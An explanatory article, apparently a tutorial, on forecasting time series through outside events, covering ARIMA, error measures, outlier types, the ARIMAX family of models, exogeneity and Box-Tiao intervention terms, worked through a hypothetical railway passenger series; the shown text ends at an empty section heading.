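# Using outside events as inputs to time series forecasts: ARIMAX, intervention terms and forecasting through shocks

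## Forecasts from history alone, and what an outside event does to them

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand, weekly sales of a product or monthly unemployment. Time series forecasting estimates later values from the information available now. Power companies use it to schedule generators, shops to order stock and hospitals to plan rotas. Most methods fit a pattern, such as a steady level, a trend or a weekly cycle, to the series' own past values and extend it forward.

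A history-only forecaster predicts a series from its own past values alone. A strike, a new law or a lockdown affects its forecasts only after the event has changed those values. An event-aware model also receives information about the event itself, such as a calendar date, a count of news reports or a flag that marks the days of a lockdown. In 1975, the statisticians George Box and George Tiao published a way to include a dated event in a time series model, but history-only forecasting remains the usual starting point, even among the newest tools. Most large neural networks pretrained on many series take only one series as input, as Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) point out in *$t_0$*, their report on a network that does accept outside variables.

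### Origin, horizon and interval

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which the forecasting begins, and the horizon as the future period that the forecast covers. Here $\hat{y}_{n+h}$ is the forecast, made at origin $n$, of the value $h$ steps later.

That single number is the point forecast. A forecast interval adds a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, often 95%. In the encyclopaedic survey *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) treat the point forecast, the interval and the full probability distribution together as "the forecast". An interval normally widens with the horizon because each further step adds uncertainty.

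### The three parts of ARIMA

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the standard family of statistical models for forecasting a series from its history alone. Each part of the name corresponds to a simple equation.

Autoregression predicts a value from the value before it:

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ and $\phi$ are constants the forecaster estimates from the data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random part of the new value, which averages zero. If $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, the series has a long-run mean of $c/(1-\phi)$ and gradually returns to it after every disturbance. With $\phi = 0.6$, 60% of any gap from the mean remains after one period and 36% after two.

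Some series have no such mean. A share price wanders, and its average over the last decade is no guide to where it will settle. Differencing replaces the values by their changes:

$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

The forecaster models the changes and then adds up the forecast changes to recover the level. This step is the "integrated" in ARIMA's name, and the textbook chapter *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* explains that integration here means the reverse of differencing.

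A moving average term carries part of the last surprise into the present:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta\, \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model differences a series $d$ times, then uses $p$ past values and $q$ past errors to forecast it. Forecasters usually choose $d$ with a statistical test on the history. After a shock, that choice determines whether the forecasts return to the old level or stay near the new one.

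Two very common methods belong to the same family. A random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), is $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and its best forecast at every horizon is simply the last value; forecasters call this the naïve forecast. Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and forecasts that level for all future periods:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how far one new observation moves the level. The method gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta = \alpha - 1$, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. None of these equations has a term for outside events such as a strike or a law, but ARIMAX models do.

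### A drop from 100 to 60

A hypothetical railway line has carried about 100,000 passengers a week for years, but last week it carried 60,000. Three forecasters that use only this history now predict its passenger numbers for the next three weeks.

Suppose a weekly series that has been running at 100 drops to 60. A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), with $\phi = 0.6$ and a mean of 100 has a constant of $c = 40$. It forecasts $40 + 0.6 \times 60 = 76$ for the next week, then $40 + 0.6 \times 76 = 85.6$, then 91.4. A random walk forecasts 60 for every later week. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the newest observation lowers its level from 100 to $0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 100 = 88$ and forecasts 88 for every later week. If the series stays at 60, the level falls to 79.6 after the next observation and to 73.7 after the one following. The level comes within five points of 60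 after six observations at 60, counting the first.

Suppose a landslide had closed the track for part of one week and traffic returns to 100. The random walk forecast is 40 too low at every horizon. The AR(1) forecast is 24 too low in the first week but closes most of the gap by the third. Exponential smoothing does best, but only because it reacted least to the 60. Ignoring the 60 altogether would have given the correct forecast of 100.

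Suppose instead that a rival line has opened and traffic stays at 60. The random walk forecast is then exactly right. The AR(1) predicts a recovery, so its error grows with the horizon, from 16 too high in the first week to 25.6 in the second and 31.4 in the third.

If the weekly noise $\varepsilon_t$ is normal with a standard deviation of 5, the AR(1)'s 95% interval for next week runs from about 66 to 86, and the interval around the smoothed level runs from 78 to 98. Neither interval contains 60 or 100. Their widths come from calm years, so they reflect ordinary noise but not the uncertainty about whether last week's change was temporary or lasting.

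### Scoring the forecasts

To compare forecasters over many periods, analysts average their errors $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) over $n$ forecasts are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2$$

and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which puts it back in the units of the series. Over the three weeks after the drop, the MAE of each forecaster depends almost entirely on what happens next:

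| What the series does next | AR(1) | Random walk | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 100 at once | 15.7 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Recovers gradually (76, 85.6, 91.4) | 0.0 | 24.3 | 5.9 |
| Stays at 60 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 28.0 |

A shock raises the RMSE more than the MAE. In a test of 100 one-week forecasts with the noise above, a single error of 40 lifts the MAE from about 4.0 to 4.4, which a reader could easily miss, and the RMSE from 5.0 to about 6.4. If a long test includes only one crisis, a forecaster that failed badly in it can therefore still look respectable, especially on MAE.

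Squared errors also favour the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas absolute errors favour the median, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain. If the drop has an even chance of lasting, the forecast for next week with the lowest expected squared error is 80, although neither outcome would produce that value. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives a similar example from nature. The waits between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser tend to be either long or short, so a wait close to the mean is unlikely.

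MAE and RMSE depend on the units, which makes them useless for comparing railway passengers with megawatts. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average one-step error of the naïve forecast on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

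where $T$ is the length of the training data. A value of 2 means errors about twice as large as those of the naïve forecast in training. On the railway line the typical week-to-week change in normal times would be about 4.5, so the AR(1)'s MAE of 15.7 after the landslide becomes a MASE of 3.5. The yardstick comes from the calm period, and a shock in the test period will push up everybody's MASE, good forecasters and bad.

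A skill score states the improvement over a reference forecaster as a share of the improvement that perfection would bring. For error measures whose perfect value is zero it reduces to

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecaster}}{\text{error of the reference}}$$

A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the reference, and a negative score means it is worse. With the AR(1) as reference and MAE as the error, exponential smoothing has a skill of 0.24 if the passengers return at once and −0.15 if they never do. Small samples can also bias the score. Wheatcroft shows that when two forecasters are equally good by construction and have independent errors, the expected MSE skill over $N$ forecasts is $1 - N/(N-2)$. With ten forecasts that is −0.25, even though neither forecaster is better. Tests on real disruptions often have very few events to score, so a modest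 skill score from one of them deserves some suspicion.

### Outliers, temporary effects and breaks

Statisticians have names for the ways the railway line's series could change after an event. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, describe an event at time $t_1$ that changes the series by an amount $\omega$, with $\omega\,\delta^k$ of the effect left $k$ periods later. If $\delta = 0$, the event is an additive outlier, which affects only one value. If $\delta = 1$, it is a level shift, which never fades. Values in between give a temporary change, which fades gradually, and Chen and Liu recommend 0.7 for identifying one. A strike fits none of these shapes well, since its effect stays at full strength and then ends. *Detecting Outliers*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, covers that case with a temporary level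 shift of fixed duration.

Chen and Liu's remaining type, the innovational outlier, is a large random shock that passes through the series' own dynamics. In an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.6$, its effect shrinks each period to 60% of its previous size. The middle row of the table shows this case, the only kind of shock the AR(1) can handle without an outside input.

A structural break is a broader category than any of these and covers any lasting change in the process that generates the series. It can alter the noise, the seasonal pattern or the response to prices. A break that moves the average level or growth rate to which the series returns is called a location shift. In the theory of forecast failure, location shifts are the main reason forecasts go wrong for long stretches.

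Earlier studies summarised in *Forecasting time series with outliers* (Chen and Liu, 1993) found that one-off odd values, called additive outliers, leave point forecasts largely unaffected unless they occur near the forecast origin. In the railway example, ten weeks after a one-off 60, less than a quarter of a point of its effect remains in the AR(1)'s forecast. Forecast intervals are more sensitive because the outlier inflates the estimate of the noise. One such week in a record of 100 would raise the estimated standard deviation from 5 to about 6.8 and widen every later interval by about a third.

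The problem is worse when the shock falls at the forecast origin, because the data can't yet show which type of outlier it is. The AR(1) forecast 100 and the observed value was 60, a residual of −40. An additive outlier fitted to that last point has an estimated size of −40, and so does a level shift, a temporary change or an innovational outlier, because the four types differ only in what they imply for later observations, and there are none yet. Chen and Liu prove this for ARIMA models in general and conclude that it is "impossible to empirically distinguish" the types at the end of a series. The past data do provide some weak information, since the coefficient of 0.6 summarises how quickly earlier, mostly small, departures died away, but it contains no information about the cause of this one.

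One more week of data will usually distinguish a one-off outlier from a level shift. The AR(1)'s next one-step forecast is 76, so an outlier would leave a residual of about +24 and a level shift one of about −16, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 will rarely hide that difference. The noise will often hide the difference between a level shift and a slow recovery, however, and an eight-week strike looks identical to a permanent loss of passengers until the eighth week is over.

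Statistical offices faced this problem in March 2020. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (26 March 2020), written for seasonal adjustment, advised national offices to treat the crisis observation as at least an additive outlier and to revise the type once more data had arrived. It warned that this choice implicitly assumes the underlying trend is unaffected, and said that offices expecting otherwise could start with a level shift. It recommended combining statistical criteria with economic information, and rated automatic detection from the data alone as only "acceptable".

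### What a forecaster can know about the event

A notice on the station door reading "closed until Sunday" would have answered the question that the passenger record leaves open. To use such a fact in a model, the forecaster turns it into an exogenous variable, an input measured outside the series and not affected by it. The variable's usefulness depends on when its values become available.

Some inputs, such as public holidays, planned promotions and timetable changes, have values that are known over the whole forecast horizon. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a paper on the forecasting library Darts, calls them future covariates. The model uses their actual values at each future step, so they don't need to be forecast.

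Some inputs affect the target over the forecast horizon but have no known values there, so they must be forecast first, as with next week's temperature when forecasting next week's electricity demand. The textbook notes *Dynamic regression models* forecast two weeks of demand by holding the temperature at 26 degrees, and they caution that the resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty in the temperature. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) describes a network that takes outside variables, and it lists weather forecasts among the "future-known" inputs, next to dispatch plans announced in advance. A weather forecast is available at the forecast origin but can be wrong, and *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) points out that such estimates may be less reliable than the observed history. The paper also describes a two-step procedure in which a model forecasts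 the input, then predicts the target again, treating that forecast as known, without receiving any new observations.

Finally, some inputs have no values beyond the forecast origin, such as readings from on-site sensors, counts of news stories and yesterday's volume of web searches. These can show that something has happened, and often what it was and how severe, before the target series has moved much or at all.

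One event can supply both inputs that are known in advance and inputs that are not. When a union announces a three-day strike, the strike flag is known for every day of the forecast horizon. If the strike is open-ended, the flag is known only up to the forecast origin, and its later values depend on a forecast of the negotiations. News coverage is never known past the origin. Even when the dates are certain, the model has to estimate the size of the effect, and a railway that has never had a strike has no data to estimate it from.

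## The models called ARIMAX and how they use an outside variable

To use a closure notice, the forecaster first codes it as a column of numbers, for example 1 in the week of the landslide and 0 in every other week. Forecasters have used the name ARIMAX, which is ARIMA plus an X for the exogenous variable, for models that put this column in different places in the forecasting equation. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure*, an older software manual, lists "transfer function model", "regression model with ARMA errors" and "ARIMAX model" as different names for ARIMA models with input series. The statistician Rob Hyndman distinguished between these models in *The ARIMAX model muddle*, an October 2010 Research tips blog post that many later explanations cite.

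### Three equations

The simplest versions have one input $x_t$, one autoregressive term and no differencing (ARIMA without differencing goes by the name ARMA). An ARMAX model adds the input to the autoregressive equation itself:

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

A regression with ARMA errors keeps the input out of the autoregression. The input moves the series directly, and only the remainder $\eta_t$, the part that the input does not account for, has a memory:

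$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = \phi\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A transfer function model, which Box and Jenkins popularised, gives the input's effect $f_t$ a memory of its own, separate from that of the noise:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + f_t + \eta_t, \qquad f_t = \delta f_{t-1} + \omega x_t, \qquad \eta_t = \phi\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

To compare them, statisticians use the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one period, so that $Bx_t = x_{t-1}$. Dividing by $(1-\phi B)$ then means adding up the past with fading weights: $x_t + \phi x_{t-1} + \phi^2 x_{t-2} + \dots$ The ARMAX equation is $(1-\phi B)y_t = c + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, and dividing it through gives

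$$y_t = \frac{c}{1-\phi} + \frac{\beta}{1-\phi B}\,x_t + \frac{1}{1-\phi B}\,\varepsilon_t$$

The input and the noise now have the same denominator. ARMAX is therefore a transfer function model with $\delta = \phi$, and a regression with ARMA errors is one with $\delta = 0$. The general form, given in lecture slides from Florida State University, allows several terms in each numerator and denominator and a delay before the effect begins.

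The regression can also take the ARMAX form. Multiplying it by $(1-\phi B)$ gives

$$y_t = (1-\phi)\beta_0 + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \beta x_t - \phi\beta\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is an ARMAX equation with last period's input added. The added term cancels the part of the input's effect that $y_{t-1}$ would otherwise carry forward. *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations*, from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, gives a similar example with two autoregressive coefficients, 0.8 and −0.4, and an input effect of 0.5. The ARMAX version has coefficients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 on the current input and the previous two.

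Ordinary ARMAX software does not enforce that link between the coefficients, so it estimates each one separately from the data. In MathWorks' trial on 100 simulated observations, the true values, scaled to the current input, were 1, −0.8 and 0.4, and the unconstrained estimates were 1.05, −0.69 and 0.45. The loss of accuracy is small with one input and a hundred observations, but it grows with every extra input and lag.

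### An input worth 10

Suppose an event adds 10,000 passengers to the railway line in the week it begins, and $\phi$ is 0.6 as before. The table gives the extra passengers, in thousands, under each model. The transfer function row uses $\delta = 0.3$.

| Model | Input | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMAX | One week | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Regression with AR errors | One week | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
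| Transfer function | One week | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ARMAX | Lasting | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 21.76 | 25 |
| Regression with AR errors | Lasting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Transfer function | Lasting | 10 | 13 | 13.9 | 14.17 | 14.3 |

In the ARMAX model, 60% of last week's departure from normal carries over to this week, whatever caused it. A lasting input adds 10 each week on top of what carries over, so the total settles at $\beta/(1-\phi) = 10/0.4 = 25$.

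Either pattern can be right, depending on the event. Win Vector's *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) gives the example of a car park. People who park for a concert do not affect next week's numbers, which suits a regression with ARMA errors. A marketing campaign may attract drivers who keep coming back, which suits ARMAX. On the railway, a festival resembles the concert and a sale of annual passes resembles the campaign.

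In an ARMAX model, the effect of an event also has to fade at the same rate as ordinary noise. *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs* (Hamaker and Mulder, 2026) gives the example of anger-management training whose benefit holds for a while, then slips slowly, then falls faster. No ARMAX model can produce that curve. With more autoregressive terms, the modeled effect can change sign. For autoregressive coefficients of 1 and −0.5, a one-period input of 10 gives effects of 10, 10, 5, 0 and −2.5 over five periods, whether or not the event's real effect reversed.

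Differencing widens the gap between the models. MathWorks' ARIMAX equation differences the series but not the input. With $\phi = 0.6$ and one difference, a one-week festival adds 10, 6, 3.6 and so on to the weekly changes, and the level ends up permanently 25 higher. A regression with ARIMA errors differences both sides, so the festival's effect still lasts one week.

### Reading the coefficient

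In a regression with ARMA errors, $\beta$ has its usual meaning, the change in $y_t$ associated with a one-unit increase in $x_t$. The textbook section *Regression with ARIMA errors in R* relates quarterly growth in US consumer spending to growth in income from 1970 to 2010 and estimates a coefficient of 0.203, with a standard error of 0.046. In a quarter when income grew one percentage point faster, spending therefore tended to grow about 0.2 points faster.

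An ARMAX coefficient of 10 is the effect in the first period, given last period's value of the series. The lasting effect of a permanent change is 25 here, so a reader who takes the 10 in the software's output as the whole effect understates it by more than half.

Fitting the wrong form also distorts the other coefficients. *SARIMAX and ARIMA*, part of the documentation for the Python library statsmodels, simulates 5,000 observations from a regression with an input effect of 3 and autoregressive (AR) errors with $\phi = 0.8$. Fitting a regression with AR errors gives estimates of 3.02 and 0.80. Fitting an ARMAX-type equation to the same data gives 3.03 for the input effect but only 0.18 for $\phi$. The ARMAX-type equation gives last period's value little weight because most of the variation in that value came from last period's input, which does not affect the current value.

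Hyndman's Research tips post finds little difference in forecasting ability between the two models, and MathWorks agrees. But the simulation shows that the choice of equation matters for a large, abrupt event, even to someone who only wants the forecast. Its settings imply a one-step RMSE of about 1.54 for the ARMAX-type equation and 1.0 for the regression, because the ARMAX-type equation has lost almost all of the persistence of the errors. Adding last period's input to that equation removes the problem, which also would not arise if the input were too weak to dominate the series.

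### Estimating the coefficients

For any trial values of $\beta_0$, $\beta$ and $\phi$, the software can work out the shocks that the regression with AR errors implies. It subtracts the regression part from the series and then subtracts what the previous remainder would have predicted:

$$\varepsilon_t = (y_t - \beta_0 - \beta x_t) - \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \beta_0 - \beta x_{t-1})$$

Maximum likelihood chooses the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. If the shocks are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the first of the $T$ observations is taken as given, the quantity to maximise is

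$$\ln L = -\frac{T-1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\varepsilon_t^2$$

For the coefficients, this means making the sum of squared $\varepsilon_t$ as small as possible. The R function `arima()` first minimises such a sum to find starting values, according to R Documentation's *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series*. It then maximises the exact likelihood with a Kalman filter, which predicts each observation from the earlier ones and uses the error to update its estimates. The filter also handles missing values.

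Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squares of $\eta_t$ instead, as if each week's remainder were independent of the last. According to *Dynamic regression models*, the coefficients are then no longer the best available, the significance tests are wrong, and the usual criteria for comparing models are misleading. If both the input and the errors have a persistence of 0.6, the true standard error of $\beta$ is nearly one and a half times the one least squares gives.

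### Differencing the series and its inputs together

Least squares does much worse when the errors wander like a random walk. Two unrelated random walks each drift up or down for long stretches, so over any given period they will usually appear to move together or in opposition. Regressing one on the other then tends to show a strong and "significant" relationship, which statisticians call a spurious regression. Dalgaard (2015), in *Fix for bug in arima function*, told other R developers that the coefficients on such data "will be inconsistent or at least severely inefficient". Inconsistent means that more data would not bring the estimates closer to their true values.

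The remedy is to difference the series and every input the same number of times:

$$y'_t = \beta x'_t + \eta'_t$$

Differencing leaves $\beta$ unchanged and cancels the constant $\beta_0$. Economists call two series cointegrated if they wander but stay close to each other, so that $y_t - \beta x_t$ does not wander. The teaching page *Dynamic regression and "ARIMAX" models* notes that such series are an exception and can be regressed without differencing.

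Differencing affects how precisely an event's effect can be estimated. After differencing, a flag that goes from 0 to 1 and stays there becomes a 1 in the week of the change and 0 in every other week. If the errors are a pure random walk, the estimated effect of the rival line is the change in passengers in the week it opened. Another year of data at the new level does not make that estimate more precise, because under this model all later changes come from the random walk.

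### Putting the forecast together

A forecast from a regression with AR errors has two parts, which the software computes separately and adds:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \beta_0 + \beta x_{n+h} + \phi^h \eta_n$$

The regression part needs the input's value at the future date, which the forecaster may also have to predict. The ARIMA part starts from the last remainder $\eta_n$, whose effect fades as the forecast reaches further ahead.

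The railway's fall from 100 to 60 shows how much the choice of equation matters. Suppose the mean of 100 and the $\phi$ of 0.6 come from years of calm data, and the forecaster adds a flag for the event. Last week's value is the only evidence of the event's effect, so both models estimate the flag's coefficient as −40. The table shows their forecasts for the next three weeks.

| Model | Landslide: flag on for one week | Rival line: flag stays on |
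|---|---|---|
| History-only AR(1) | 76, 85.6, 91.4 | 76, 85.6, 91.4 |
| ARMAX | 76, 85.6, 91.4 | 36, 21.6, 13.0 |
| Regression with AR errors | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 60, 60 |

After the landslide, once the flag is back at 0, the ARMAX forecast is $40 + 0.6 \times 60$ with or without the flag, so knowing about the landslide does not improve it. For the rival line, the ARMAX forecast is absurd, because a first-week effect of −40 implies a lasting effect of $-40/0.4 = -100$, which would leave the line with no passengers. If traffic stays at 60, later estimates of the coefficient move towards −16, which gives the correct lasting effect of −40, but in the first weeks the forecasts are far worse than the history-only ones.

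The regression forecasts both cases correctly because the example assumes that both events take full effect at once. If passengers had returned gradually over several weeks after the landslide, the ARMAX forecasts would have been better. A flag alone does not specify how an event's effect develops, so the choice of equation determines this, even when the forecaster has not thought about it.

### Which software fits which model

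The name a software package uses doesn't reliably indicate which model it fits. Stata's documentation, *arima*, uses "ARMAX" for a regression with ARMA errors. The `arimax()` function in the R package TSA fits transfer functions, according to R Documentation's *Fitting an ARIMA model with Exogeneous Variables*, whose example uses the collapse in air travel in September 2001. SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* also covers transfer functions, with plain regression as the simplest case.

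| Function | Model it fits when given an input | Source |
|---|---|---|
| R: `arima()`, and `Arima()` and `auto.arima()` in the forecast package | Regression with ARIMA errors | Research tips |
| R: `ARIMA()` in the fable package | Regression with ARIMA errors | *Dynamic regression models* |
| R: `arimax()` in the TSA package | Transfer function | R Documentation |
| Python: `SARIMAX` and `ARIMA` in statsmodels | Regression with ARIMA errors | statsmodels |
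| Python: `AutoReg` in statsmodels | ARMAX without moving average terms | statsmodels |
| Python: `ARIMAX` in PyFlux | ARMAX | Win Vector |
| MATLAB: `regARIMA` | Regression with ARIMA errors | MathWorks |
| MATLAB: `arima` | ARMAX | MathWorks |
| Stata: `arima` | Regression with ARMA errors | Stata |
| SAS: `PROC ARIMA` | Transfer function | SAS |

The constant can mean different things even within one library. On the same simulated series, `SARIMAX` in statsmodels gives an intercept of 1.99, which is the mean of the series multiplied by $1-\phi$, while `ARIMA` gives 9.77, which is the mean itself. A forecaster who is unsure what a package does can simulate a series with a known effect, as statsmodels does, and check which function recovers it.

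Some warnings about R that still circulate are out of date. In a 2010 post, Hyndman reported that `arima()` did not difference the data before estimating the regression coefficients, and advised readers to do it themselves. In July 2013 the R Project (2013) changed how the function finds starting values for those coefficients in differenced models. In April 2015, *Fix for bug in arima function* (Perry, 2015) reported a separate fault, a wrong divisor in the noise variance of differenced models with inputs, which would have affected forecast intervals. The R Project (2015) recorded a correction on 28 May. *Regression with ARIMA errors in R* states that `Arima()` differences every variable before it estimates the model.

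### Exogeneity, and inputs that react to the series

Every model in the table treats the input as exogenous. Hamaker and Mulder define an exogenous input as one that is uncorrelated with the current and past shocks $\varepsilon_t$. If earlier values of the series affect the input, they recommend a multivariate model, which predicts the series and the input together. In a forecast of railway passenger numbers, the weather is exogenous, but a ticket price is not if managers cut it whenever trains run empty.

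How strict the condition must be depends on how the model is used, and econometricians have a term for each version. Estimating the coefficients often requires only that the input be unrelated to the current shock (weak exogeneity). This can hold even when managers set this week's price by looking at last week's passenger numbers, since those numbers are already in the model. Forecasting several weeks ahead from a fixed path of prices also requires that passenger numbers have no influence on later prices (strong exogeneity), because otherwise a bad week would change that path. Predicting the effect of a new pricing policy requires that the coefficient stay the same when the policy changes (super exogeneity).

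A lockdown imposed in response to case counts can fail the last of these conditions badly and still help a forecaster. Suppose a region normally has 100 new cases a week, a surge adds 30 and a lockdown removes 20. For simplicity, assume nothing carries over between weeks. Officials hear of each surge from hospitals before the counts rise, and lock down in every surge week and no other. The record has 110 cases in every lockdown week and 100 in every other week, so a regression gives the lockdown a coefficient of *plus* 10.

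A forecaster who hears that a lockdown starts on Monday and predicts 110 will be right, but a minister who reads the same coefficient as the effect of the policy will wrongly conclude that lockdowns cause infections. If the minister imposes a lockdown in a calm week, the model predicts 110 and the outcome is 80. If the minister does not impose one during a surge, the model predicts 100 and the outcome is 130. The forecasts were good only because officials kept to their old rule, so if the rule changes, the forecasts will be wrong as well as the policy advice.

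The coefficient combines the effect of the lockdown with the effect of the surge that prompted it. Neither more data from the same officials nor a switch from ARMAX to a regression with ARMA errors would separate the two. Adding a variable that measures the surge, such as the hospital reports, could separate them, provided officials sometimes responded differently to similar reports.

An example with real data in Stata's documentation shows a milder case of the same problem. It relates US consumer spending to the money supply from 1959 to 1981, with an estimated coefficient of 1.12. The example uses data only up to 1981 because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later adjusted the money supply heavily to control inflation, which made the relationship much more complex.

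*Dynamic regression* (Hamaker and Mulder, 2026) describes two ways to estimate the effect of an action, using the example of a man who wants to know whether cycling improves his mood. He can measure whatever influences both his mood and his decision to cycle, such as the weather and his energy that day, and include it in the model. Or he can choose his cycling days at random, so that his reasons for cycling no longer determine when he cycles. Randomizing is often possible for a shop's promotions but rarely for a government's lockdown.

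## Intervention terms: describing the shape of an event's effect

On a real railway, some commuters would keep driving for weeks after a landslide, and a rival line might need a year to win its full share of the traffic. A flag that switches the whole effect on or off at once would fit both cases poorly. Intervention analysis lets the forecaster model how an event's effect grows or fades over time. Box and Tiao introduced it in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and to the consumer price index.

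The R tutorial *Intervention Analysis* quotes the question they wanted to answer: whether a change "of the kind expected actually occurred", and what its nature and size were. The analyst therefore needs the date of the event and some idea of the effect's likely shape. (Detecting events whose date is unknown is a separate problem.) The model has two parts:

$$y_t = m_t + N_t$$

Here $N_t$ is an ARIMA process that represents the path the series would have followed without the event. The term $m_t$ is the change due to the event, and it is zero until the event begins. This is a transfer function model whose input is an indicator variable for the event's timing.

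### Pulses, steps and ramps

Let $T$ be the period in which the event begins. The pulse $P_t$ equals 1 in period $T$ and 0 in every other period. The step $S_t$ equals 0 before $T$ and 1 from $T$ onwards. If $x_t$ is one of these indicators, the transfer function rule for its effect is

$$m_t = \delta\, m_{t-1} + \omega x_t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m_t = \frac{\omega}{1-\delta B}\,x_t$$

In each period the indicator adds $\omega$, and a share $\delta$ of the previous period's effect carries over.

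Suppose $\omega$ is −30 thousand railway passengers a week and $\delta = 0.5$. With a step, the effect in thousands is −30 in the first week, $0.5 \times (-30) - 30 = -45$ in the second and $0.5 \times (-45) - 30 = -52.5$ in the third. It approaches the value $m$ that satisfies $m = 0.5m - 30$, which is −60, or $\omega/(1-\delta)$ in general. With a pulse, the input is zero after the first week, so the effect halves each week, from −30 to −15 to −7.5.

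| Shape | Term | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | $\omega P_t$ | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decaying pulse | $\frac{\omega}{1-\delta B}P_t$ | −30 | −15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Step | $\omega S_t$ | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Gradual step | $\frac{\omega}{1-\delta B}S_t$ | −30 | −45 | −52.5 | −60 |
| Ramp | $\frac{\omega}{1-B}S_t$ | −30 | −60 | −90 | no limit |

A step is the running total of a pulse, so setting $\delta = 1$ turns a decaying pulse into a step and a gradual step into a ramp. Chen and Liu's additive outlier, temporary change and level shift are all pulses with different values of $\delta$.

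The textbook chapter *Time Series Regression Models* measures the speed of a gradual step by its half-life, the number of periods it takes to reach half the final effect. The half-life is $\log(0.5)/\log(\delta)$, which is one period at $\delta = 0.5$ and 6.6 periods at $\delta = 0.9$.

Early on, small errors in $\delta$ can greatly change the forecast of the eventual loss. Suppose a forecaster estimates the gradual step from its first two weeks, and noise moves the second week's effect from −45 to −40 or −50. The estimate of $\delta$ becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and the forecast of the eventual loss becomes 45 or 90 instead of 60.

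Other effects need a combination of indicators. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, put a pulse and a step into the same rule:

$$m_t = \delta\, m_{t-1} + \omega_1 P_t + \omega_2 S_t$$

The effect starts at $\omega_1 + \omega_2$ and settles at $\omega_2/(1-\delta)$. Their text mistakenly prints $1+\delta$ in the denominator, which contradicts their own derivation of the limit for a lasting intervention. Their example is surgery that keeps a patient inactive at first and later leaves them more mobile than before. On the railway, engineers might close the line for part of a week to install faster signalling. With $\omega_1 = -40$, $\omega_2 = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the effect would be −35, −12.5, −1.25 and +4.4 over the first four weeks and would settle at +10.

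A strike of known length can be modelled with an indicator that equals 1 during the strike and 0 otherwise. *Time Series Regression Models* also combines terms to describe a promotion that raises sales at first and then lowers them because customers have stocked up. If an effect starts late, the forecaster shifts the indicator by the length of the delay.

For choosing among these shapes, the Florida State University notes *Intervention Analysis* recommend comparing the change in the series with the known patterns or relying on intuition about the event. They warn that cross-correlations, the usual guide to choosing a transfer function, are generally useless for an indicator. At the start of an event there is no pattern to compare yet, so the forecaster has to rely on intuition and earlier events of the same kind. Some neural networks learn the response curve from many past events, so the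 forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

### Adding the effect to a forecast

Suppose the railway's normal level is 100, its noise has $\phi = 0.6$, and last week's figure was 105. An event will begin next week, and the forecaster estimates $\omega = -30$ and $\delta = 0.5$ from similar past events. The forecaster then adds each week's effect to the forecast made without the event.

| Forecast | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Eventually |
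|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the event | 103.0 | 101.8 | 101.1 | 100.6 | 100 |
| With the gradual step | 73.0 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 40 |
| With the decaying pulse | 73.0 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 96.9 | 100 |

The two forecasts that include the event are identical for the first week and differ by 30 in the second. The noise fades at a rate of 0.6, while the event's effect follows a separate rate of 0.5.

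### Effects that begin before the event

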